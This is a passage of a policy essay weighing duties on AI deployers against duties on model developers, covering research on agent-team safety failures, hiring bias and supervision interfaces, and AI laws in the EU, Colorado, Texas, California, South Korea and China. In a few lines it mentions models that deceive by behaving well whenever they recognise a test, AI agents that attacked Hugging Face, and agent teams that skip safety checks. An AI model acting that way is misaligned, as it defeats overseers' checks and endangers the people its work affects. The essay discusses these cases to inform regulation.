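1. Whether a model does harm depends on its setting, meaning what it decides, which data and tools it can reach, and who checks its work.
2. The deployer controls that setting.
3. Many harms come from models far below the frontier.
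4. Duties on developers alone leave the deployer's choices ungoverned.

Someone can accept all four and still want strict duties for frontier developers. Some investors and researchers go much further and say that law should govern only the uses of AI, not the models themselves. People often confuse the two positions, but they lead to very different laws.

### Why the setting matters

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the first premise. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and that the details are attached. The malicious part is the attachment, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. A developer could reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by making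 it refuse to write emails at all, which would also block ordinary marketing emails.

Their other examples are similar. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would mostly ask general questions about biology. A model that stated only facts could still help spread disinformation, because a person can add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

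They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say their argument, which is mainly about misuse, applies less strongly to bias and accidents.

The first premise, that harm depends on the setting, also seems weaker for AI agents. An agent that breaks into a company network carries out the whole attack, so the model has far more of the context than one that writes a single email. OpenAI was able to make GPT-6 Astra refuse most forbidden cyber requests. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. The premise is easier to defend if it claims only that harm often depends on the setting.

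Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also doesn't by itself justify duties on deployers. Against phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, but the companies that run these may have no connection to the model that wrote the email. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, which would cover a cloud company but not a hospital that buys note-taking software. Justifying duties on the hospital requires evidence that ordinary configuration choices change how much harm a model does.

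### Experiments on configuration

The most detailed evidence comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They gave the agents 400 synthetic patient records and tested each program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases, the fewest that would meet the target, would cost $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

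For each of five Anthropic models, the researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

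Agents in a team tended to stick to their own part of the job. They were less likely than lone agents to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix it once they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They estimate that these three behaviours account for 84% of the difference between a lone agent and a team.

They then tried several changes to the basic team:

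| Change to the basic team | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain that testing, noticing and fixing explain |
|---|---|---|
| Use one agent instead | 24.1 | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 (possibly chance) | 74% |
| Name a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety document and safety lead together | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole program, and could change anyone's files. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious in their own parts. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The safety lead alone gave uneven results on two of the models, and only the lead and the document together worked reliably.

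In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, about half of which were misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. The combination again worked best, though the Opus 4.6 team still trailed the single agent by 8 points. When teams wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1's ethics scores above those of a single agent.

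A developer that tested Mythos Preview only as a single agent, or only on the news task, would have had little warning of the sepsis result. Whoever assembles a team of agents decides whether it has a safety lead, and for medical software that could well be the software firm or the hospital. But the model clearly matters too, because the same arrangement lowered the score by 59 points with one model and by 1 point with another. All five models also came from one developer, and the researchers designed the goals to conflict, so a higher safety score always meant a higher bill, which a real hospital might have reasons to resist.

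A much smaller change can matter in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), four models that assessed job applicants showed minimal gender bias when the prompt was simple. When the researchers added realistic details about the employer, all four substantially favoured women. The bias remained when they removed every phrase about diversity from a description of Meta, and it also appeared with a description of Palantir's culture and a job in Texas. An employer might add such a description to help the model judge who would fit in. A developer that tested only with simple prompts would have missed the effect.

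### What deployers control and what they cannot see

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, uses the second premise to argue that each duty should fall on whoever controls the relevant choice. If an AI agent that manages a website proposes deleting an article, the model produces the proposal, but the website's software determines whether the agent may delete anything, whether someone can undo the deletion and whether there is a record. Under Buytaert's rule, model developers would answer for testing and release, and websites that distribute models would answer for the origin and integrity of the files. Companies that build products would answer for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

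He compares this with road safety. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet government standards, and drivers must pass a test. In many American states, a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

Buytaert firmly supports open-weight models, and his rule suits that side of the debate because it takes some attention off the decision to publish a model. But he would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

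Deployers also control how people supervise AI. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants approved or rejected requests from AI agents. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional approval prompt, 39 with a chronological log, and 29 with a display that presented the same facts as the log in terms of their consequences. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the difference between the log and the display may be due to chance. Approvals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

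A law that only required human approval would allow the conventional approval prompt, with which people let through more than half of the unsafe requests. A legislature that wants doctors to check AI summaries should also consider what the doctors see on the screen.

Even good supervision may not remove a model's flaws. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored recruiters' shortlists for gender fairness, with higher scores meaning fairer lists. AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters reviewed the recommendations, the score rose to 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 that recruiters achieved by searching without AI.

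Deployers can't fix some flaws that form in training. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese CVs. All five favoured women, even when instructed to disregard the applicant's name and gender. An employer that gave the same instructions might believe it had solved the problem. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* reduced bias to low levels by intervening inside the models, but customers who use a model through an API generally can't do that.

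Deception is even harder to detect, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass every check that a hospital runs. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including checking the training data for security vulnerabilities and making the model resistant to attempts to trick it. If a law made hospitals guarantee that a model had no hidden flaws, they could comply only by not using it.

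This is a good objection to some duties, but deployers should still do the checks they can. The employer can test the model with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, count how often each succeeds, and stop using the model if the gap is large, even without knowing what caused it. Similarly, if a hospital doesn't let its notes software write medication orders, a deceptive model can do less damage even if nobody detects the deception.

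Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, proposed that developers selling models for high-risk uses such as hiring or medicine should have to hand over the model itself, with documentation about its data and training. Buyers could then test it as much as they liked without paying for each query, and would bear full responsibility for how they used it. Engler conceded that this would probably make deliberate misuse mildly worse.

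Giving deployers a model's weights has surely become riskier since 2022, because the best models can now break into company networks. A hospital with the weights would also be unlikely to find a deceptive tendency that the developer had missed. Requiring developers to share test results and warn customers about known flaws seems more realistic. Deployers' duties would then work properly only if developers had duties too.

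### Harms from ordinary models and the burden on trivial uses

Unfair hiring software is older than today's frontier models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2020 systematic review by Köchling and Wehner that found pervasive discrimination and unfairness in hiring algorithms, from applicant screening to decisions about staff development. No model of that time came close to the EU's or California's compute threshold. A program that misses most sepsis cases is also just as deadly whether it runs on a simple formula or a frontier model.

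But deployer duties would not deal with every harm from weaker models. Engler also described harms that come from models being freely available, such as fake pornography and harassment. Many of the culprits are individuals who would ignore a duty to assess risks, and Engler expected other measures, such as content moderation by online platforms, to help more.

Ordinary AI is so widespread that a duty on everyone who deploys it would mostly affect harmless uses. Engler warned that draft EU rules for general-purpose models would have covered an image model adapted to recommend clothes. Suppose a million businesses use AI, 2% of them use it for something that could seriously hurt someone, and the law requires each business to spend ten hours on an assessment. They would spend ten million hours, including 9.8 million on low-risk uses such as advertising copy and spam filters.

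Lawmakers could reduce this burden by limiting the duties to serious decisions, as the EU and Colorado have tried to do in different ways. In the example, this would save nearly all the wasted hours, although businesses would still have to find out whether the law applied to them. The duties could also depend on the size of the business. A small clinic might only have to keep records and report serious injuries, while a hospital chain would also have to test the software on its own cases.

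Neither limit is perfect. A three-person company might screen 100,000 job applicants a year, so the number of people affected is probably a better measure than the number of staff. A law about decisions might also miss an agent that deletes a hospital's records by mistake. To cover such cases, a legislature could draw on Buytaert's emphasis on permissions and impose duties on anyone who lets an agent take consequential actions without approval, whatever the agent's purpose.

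### Existing law and unforeseen uses

The fourth premise is overstated, because general law already governs many of the deployer's choices. For example, a hospital can be liable for negligence and an employer for discrimination. Ball argues that this liability gives firms a reason to take care before they deploy AI. He objects that compulsory assessments add paperwork without settling what responsible deployment is, and would prefer regulators to write measurable standards for the industries they oversee.

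Liability works much better when victims know that something went wrong. A patient who has an allergic reaction will probably learn that an AI summary of her records left out the allergy. If a biased model rejects a man's CV, he will probably assume that someone else was better qualified, and he won't sue. A duty to test for harm in advance is therefore most useful where victims are unlikely to notice the harm, and much less useful where injuries are obvious and courts already work well.

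Legislators also can't list every use in advance, as Ball and Ramakrishnan object. In 2022, Engler gave searching legal documents, writing advertisements, grading essays and detecting toxic speech as examples of how varied a language model's uses could be, but he did not mention teams of agents that write medical software.

A law could instead name serious outcomes, such as physical injury or job loss, but organisations would find it harder to tell whether it applied to them. The nurse who tries AI on discharge instructions is probably doing something harmless, but a mistranslated dose could injure a patient. A regulator could publish examples and update them faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Ball's measurable standards would also help, for instance by setting an acceptable error rate for doses.

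Making developers answer for every use would avoid the need for a list, but it would be unfair and probably harmful. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, compares it to making an artist liable for any offence caused by other people's adaptations of her work, which would lead her to allow very few adaptations. Howell was arguing against laws such as SB 1047, but her point also supports the case for deployer duties, because if developers are not responsible for everything that happens downstream, somebody else has to be.

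### Governing uses and leaving models alone

The view that law should govern only uses is especially popular with technology investors. Perault (2025) states it most clearly in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He compares AI to a hammer. If someone hurts another person with one, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how companies make hammers. Perault wants prosecutors to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection against people who break them with AI. He accepts that this may require more technical training and better coordination between agencies. Like revenue thresholds, this approach would suit the start-ups in which his employer, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests.

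The comparison supports his position less well if the tool is a car instead of a hammer, because the law regulates both how companies build cars and how people drive them.

In January 2026, a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* took a slightly more cautious position, arguing that policymakers should focus on harmful uses until they better understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing tools. The same month, Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, said in evidence to a group of British parliamentarians, "Do not regulate research and development," according to the CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). But he wanted regulation wherever AI may have a big impact on people's rights.

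Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also recommended a focus on uses when he testified to Congress in September 2025. R Street's *Testimony in Review* reports that he wanted federal law to displace both state rules on frontier models and state efforts to tackle algorithmic bias through audits or impact assessments.

When Thierer and a16z call for regulating use, they mostly mean punishing people who break general laws, so they advocate few new duties for deployers. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* states that "regulating harm aims straight at the target" and objects to the cost of audits and impact assessments. Under this approach, a hospital would have no AI-specific duty to test its notes software before a patient was hurt. LeCun's version is closer to the case for deployer duties, because rules for AI that affects people's rights could apply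 before anyone was harmed.

They also propose some measures aimed at models themselves. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office could test models for national security risks, including help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human control. The roadmap also raises the possibility of requiring developers to disclose basic facts such as a model's release date, intended uses and licence, with an exemption for less powerful models. Thierer wanted federal technical bodies to help write standards for frontier models.

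A law that governed only uses would leave large gaps. The hammer analogy fits only when a person is using the tool, and no customer was using OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Such a law would also not require developers to protect unreleased weights from theft or check models for deception before release, so hospitals that use the models would inherit any hidden flaws.

Punishment can also come too late or cost too much. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Police would have to respond to each case, while the developer might have little or no obligation to prevent the next 10,000. He thinks it is unjust for law enforcement and taxpayers to bear the whole burden. Prosecution after a biological weapon attack would be little comfort, and the attacker might be dead or abroad.

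Supporters can reply that the same models help defenders. The a16z roadmap even says that AI creates no net new risk in cybersecurity, because it strengthens both sides. That could prove true over several years, but it depends on defenders adopting the tools as quickly as attackers do, and hospitals are often slow to update their computers. The argument for waiting until marginal risks are clearer has also weakened. For hacking, at least, AISI's Zero Energy tests have already measured a large difference between one OpenAI model and its successors.

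## Laws that place duties on deployers

The European Union and Colorado have passed the most ambitious laws on the use of AI, but as of December 2026 no deployer had been required to comply with the main part of either law. The EU has postponed its rules on AI used in hiring, credit and similar areas until the end of 2027. Colorado delayed its 2024 law, then repealed it before it took effect and passed a narrower one. Texas legislators abandoned a broad bill for a law that deals mostly with deliberate wrongdoing.

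### How the EU's AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for systems. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product that contains one, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Both sets place the heaviest duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

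The provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Some companies that modify a general-purpose model also count as its provider.

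The second set covers high-risk systems. These include systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. A system with a listed purpose can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Scoring job applicants on their CVs will nearly always count as profiling.

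Suppose a recruitment software firm builds a tool on another company's general model. The tool ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview.

| Company | Role | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; testing and incident reports if there is systemic risk | August 2, 2025 |
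| Recruitment software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, checks on data, accuracy and security, instructions for use, a formal assessment before sale, monitoring afterwards | December 2, 2027 |
| Supermarket chain | Deployer of a high-risk system | Proper use, human oversight, monitoring, records, notice to applicants | December 2, 2027 |

Article 26 sets out what the supermarket chain will have to do. It must:

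- follow the software firm's instructions for use
- put trained people with real authority in charge of overseeing the tool
- make sure that any data it feeds in is relevant and representative
- monitor the tool, and if it seems to endanger applicants' rights, stop using it and tell the software firm and the regulator
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them

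If the chain also used such a tool to promote or monitor its own staff, it would have to tell them and their representatives first. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for a small firm.

Article 26 doesn't require the chain to test the tool for bias. As a private employer, the chain also doesn't have to assess the tool's effect on people's rights in advance, because Article 27 requires that only of public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Testing is mainly the software firm's job, which makes sense for flaws that every customer would share. But the details that each employer adds can bring out gender bias, as they did in one of the hiring experiments, and the software firm can't test every customer's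 version. The chain's duties on data and monitoring might cover such testing, but neither explicitly requires it.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 lists three actions that would each make the supermarket chain take on all of a system provider's duties. One is putting its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, as it might if it passed the ranking tool to its franchisees as its own product. Another is substantially modifying a high-risk system, for instance by adding a feature that scores applicants' facial expressions, which would also conflict with the Act's ban on reading emotions at work.

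A simpler example would be letting the tool reject people automatically when the software firm had assessed it only for ranking them. The third is changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose that instead of the chain buying the ranking tool, a manager connects a general chatbot to the applicants' files and tells it to pick the best twenty. The chain has arguably turned a general system into a hiring system. If so, it must do the risk management, documentation and formal assessment that the recruitment software firm would otherwise have done. Lawyers could dispute whether writing a prompt changes a system's purpose, and the answer would affect many small employers.

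The chatbot's original provider must normally give the new provider information and technical access. But it need not do so if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with the heaviest duties and the least information. Still, the rule gives employers a good reason to buy a tool built for hiring instead of adapting a chatbot.

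### The EU's delay

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is an amending law that delayed the duties for high-risk systems. It came into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Clinical-notes software that counted as a medical device would probably fall under the 2028 date.

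The timetable for the model rules did not change, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the Omnibus also expands the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office and adds prohibitions, including one on systems that make intimate images of people without consent. It widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which should help the recruitment software firm, which needs data on people's ethnicity to measure ethnic bias.

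The Commission proposed the delay in a package of changes to digital law published on November 19, 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. Some governments had also not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission wanted the duties to start once standards and guidance were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text sets fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the standards may still not be ready by then.

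Missing standards are a good reason to delay the software firm's duties, because it is hard to certify a tool as accurate and robust when nobody has settled how to measure either. They are a weaker reason to delay the supermarket chain's duties. The chain does need the software firm's instructions to oversee the tool well, but telling applicants about the tool, keeping its logs and putting a trained person in charge hardly depend on a technical standard. The EU could have let the simplest deployer duties start on time.

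Campaigners objected to the wider package as well as the new dates, and European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The delay has a lasting effect because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, and so could the employers that use it. Public authorities have a final deadline for older systems, but private employers don't.

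### Colorado's first law

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment by an AI system. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year, told people about the system's role in important decisions, let them correct their data and appeal, and reported any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

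This went further than Article 26 because the supermarket chain would have had to look for discrimination itself, whether or not anyone had complained.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 "with reservations". Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill* quotes his worry about a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers". Within a month, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, signed a joint letter warning that differing state rules could hamstring small technology firms and saying they were open to delaying the law (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024).

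In 2025, Colorado legislators delayed the effective date of the state's AI law from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In March 2026, a working group proposed a replacement with the governor's strong support (Mondaq, *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, 2026). Governor Polis signed the new law, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, about six weeks before the old one would have taken effect.

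### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to a job, home, loan, school place, insurance, healthcare or essential government service. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the result. The law's duties start on January 1, 2027.

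| Deployer's duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk programme, impact assessment and yearly review | Needed for the presumption of reasonable care | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Needed for the presumption | Dropped |
| Tell people that AI is involved | Yes | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
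| Explain an unfavourable decision | Yes | Kept; within 30 days |
| Correct wrong data | Yes | Kept |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | Kept, if commercially reasonable |
| Keep records | Supporting records for assessments | At least three years after each decision |

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state has shifted its attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is fair on individual rights, because most of them survived, as did the duties that help a person challenge a decision. But the state dropped the duties most likely to uncover a pattern of bias. The new law doesn't require an employer to look for bias against women, for example, and one applicant's result can't reveal it.

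Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines human review more strictly. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply default to the system's output. A recruiter who glanced at the system's ranking and clicked "confirm" would not meet this definition.

Developers must tell deployers the system's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data, and notify them of important updates. The recruitment software firm would count as a developer here. The company that trained the general model would too if it designed or marketed the model as a component for such tools, but not if someone built the model into one without the company's knowledge.

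An employer that turned a general chatbot into a hiring tool for its own use would remain a deployer in Colorado, because the law excludes purely internal development from its definition of a developer. In the EU, the same employer might become a provider. Colorado's rule puts a much lighter burden on small businesses, but it leaves nobody responsible for documenting the tool's limits.

Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer in discrimination cases under existing state law. The act also voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) cite this as a reason to review AI contracts immediately.

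The act does little about the clinical-notes software. It exempts most healthcare providers and their contractors, except in their employment decisions. They need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, with more detail if AI helps decide who gets financial help. The act also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise information for human review. Under this law, a Colorado hospital will therefore have greater duties to a job applicant it rejects than to a patient whose summary left out an allergy.

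### Rules still in draft and a pending lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027. His first draft, published in August, extended obligations to "midstream developers", companies between the original developer and the deployer (Byte Back, 2026). Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* adds that the state asked the public to choose between two tests for whether the law covers a tool. Some of the most common recruiting tools would be covered under one test but not the other, so less than five months before the start date, an employer couldn't be sure that the law applied to it.

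In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this offer doesn't bind the office later.

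In practice, a court may give businesses extra time. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the 2024 act, arguing among other things that it violated free speech and equal protection. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. On April 27, a judge approved a pause that all parties had agreed to. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the attorney general may not open an investigation or take enforcement action over violations of the 2024 act, or of any replacement passed in the same session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

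xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The docket showed no such request by mid-November. If the rules arrive in late December, xAI can wait until late January, and the ruling could easily take months more. The new law will therefore start on January 1 unless something changes, but an employer that ignores it will probably face no state penalty for its first weeks or months.

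The 2026 act may also have removed much of what the lawsuit challenged. The federal government complained that the 2024 act pushed deployers to adjust their systems until racial and other disparities disappeared, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The 2026 act contains neither the duty nor the exemption. xAI could amend its claims, for example to argue that compulsory documentation is compelled speech. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination two months after the state had repealed it.

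### Texas and California

Texas's House Bill 1709 resembled Colorado's first law and defined a decision broadly. In March 2025 its sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, introduced a much narrower bill, House Bill 149. That bill became law in June 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026.

Texas's House Bill 149 imposes no general duty to assess or monitor AI. It forbids developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully or produce child sexual abuse material, among other things. An unequal effect on different groups is not enough to prove intent. The supermarket chain could therefore comply with this law while using a ranking tool that heavily favoured one sex, provided it didn't mean to discriminate. Federal employment law would still apply. Healthcare providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment, a duty the bill doesn't place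 on other private employers.

California instead used its privacy law. From January 1, 2027, its regulations require businesses to give notice before using automated technology for significant decisions, and in many cases to offer a way to opt out or appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares these regulations with Colorado's law. California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, and only technology that substantially replaces human judgement. Colorado's law has no exemption for small businesses and also covers tools that merely assist human judgement.

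If a trained recruiter at the supermarket chain reviews the ranking alongside the CVs and has the power to ignore it, California's rules don't cover the tool, but Colorado's still can. California's approach gives employers a reason to keep people in charge, but also a reason to overstate human involvement, which an outsider would struggle to check.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, combines both approaches. Companies whose systems took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, and that meet further conditions, must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending must have a risk management plan, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, protect users and provide human supervision.

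The Korean act places these duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. It treats those who receive the product as users, who have no comparable duties. The recruitment software firm is clearly covered, but a supermarket chain that only buys the tool appears to be a user. The act therefore doesn't cover much of what the EU calls a deployer. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised to impose none for at least the first year.

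China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, apply only to services open to the public. Anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to people in China counts as a provider, including a company that builds on another company's model through an API. Providers are responsible for the content and must stop and report illegal output and act against users who break the law. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities.

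A company that builds its own chatbot on someone else's approved model therefore has duties, although officials have created a simpler registration for it. By the end of 2024, they had recorded 302 full filings and 105 simpler registrations. This shows that a government can put duties on companies that build on other people's models, though Chinese regulators have powers that few democracies would want to copy, and much of what they check is political content. The measures exempt organisations that don't offer the service to the public, so a hospital that uses note-taking software internally has no duties under them.

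### Why the laws shrank

Demanding duties on deployers have hardly been tried. Colorado's impact assessments never took effect, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act hasn't yet, so there are no compliance records to examine. The retreats in the EU, Colorado and Texas are therefore weak evidence that duties on deployers don't work.

The closest thing to a trial of deployer duties is a New York City law that since July 2023 has required employers using certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. This result counts more against loosely defined duties with little enforcement than against deployer duties as such. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no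 published audit broke the law or was never covered.

Colorado may repeat the mistake of underfunding enforcement. Its new law covers businesses of every size, yet the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general can assign other staff to it, but that funding won't cover inspections of many employers.

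Cost estimates also differ too widely to settle the matter. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system that costs about €170,000 to build, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It expected a business using such a system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of technology regulation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and that a small business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

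Most of that €400,000 was for setting up and running a quality management system, which the Act requires of providers but not deployers. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels institute whose work for the Commission supplied the underlying figures, also objected that the €31 billion estimate was based on classifying far too much AI as high-risk. The Commission's figure is probably closer for an ordinary deployer, though the Commission proposed the law and both figures are forecasts. The larger figure does show how much a small employer's costs could rise if Article 25 makes it a provider.

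Colorado has even less data on compliance costs, and both sides have argued about affordability for more than two years without a good estimate. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed the 2024 bill, it warned of compliance costs for small businesses and quoted a forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, which doesn't measure the cost of the bill. Two years later, Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost.

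There is better evidence that the laws were badly drafted, or at least not ready. The sponsor of Colorado's first law and the official who would have enforced it soon signed the letter promising changes. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported the Colorado Technology Association's complaint that the definition of AI could describe all software. The EU set a start date before it had the standards companies needed, and Texas's definition of a decision alarmed even people who accept some rules about use. A legislature could fix each of these faults without dropping deployer duties.

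But drafting problems don't explain every provision that was removed. Colorado could have narrowed its definitions and kept the impact assessment for some deployers, such as employers that screen more than 1,000 applicants a year. It removed the assessment altogether, as affected firms would have wanted. In Europe, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and ASML, publicly asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The EU delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses by sixteen months but did not delay those for general-purpose models.

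Lobbying mattered, but firms didn't get everything they asked for. The right to a human review survived, even though the Colorado Technology Association had objected in 2024 that people would appeal any decision they disliked because they couldn't know whether discrimination had caused it. Small deployers lost the exemption they had under the old act, and companies can no longer use contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination. xAI's lawsuit didn't produce the new design, since the working group had published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have added urgency, and the pause that followed gave legislators time to finish.

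Business groups and consumer advocates both kept pressing for changes after the narrower law passed, and one of the advocates, EPIC, asked for stronger rules in October. Better drafting alone probably would not have ended the opposition. Across these laws, legislators have been most willing to keep the duties to tell people about AI and to let them ask for a human, which cost little and are easy to explain to voters. Legislators in Colorado and Texas have been much less willing to keep duties to search for harm before anyone complains, and nobody has yet measured the costs and benefits of those duties.

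## When changing a model makes the modifier responsible for it

Most of the rules described so far were written for the company that trains a model or the organisation that uses it, but a modifier does a little of both. The medical software firm that fine-tunes a general model on discharge letters has trained it, if only slightly, and neither the original developer nor the hospital took part in that training. Legislators have to decide how large a change must be before the firm takes on a developer's responsibility for the resulting model.

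### Two ways to raise risk

A modifier can make a model more capable, or it can weaken the model's safeguards.

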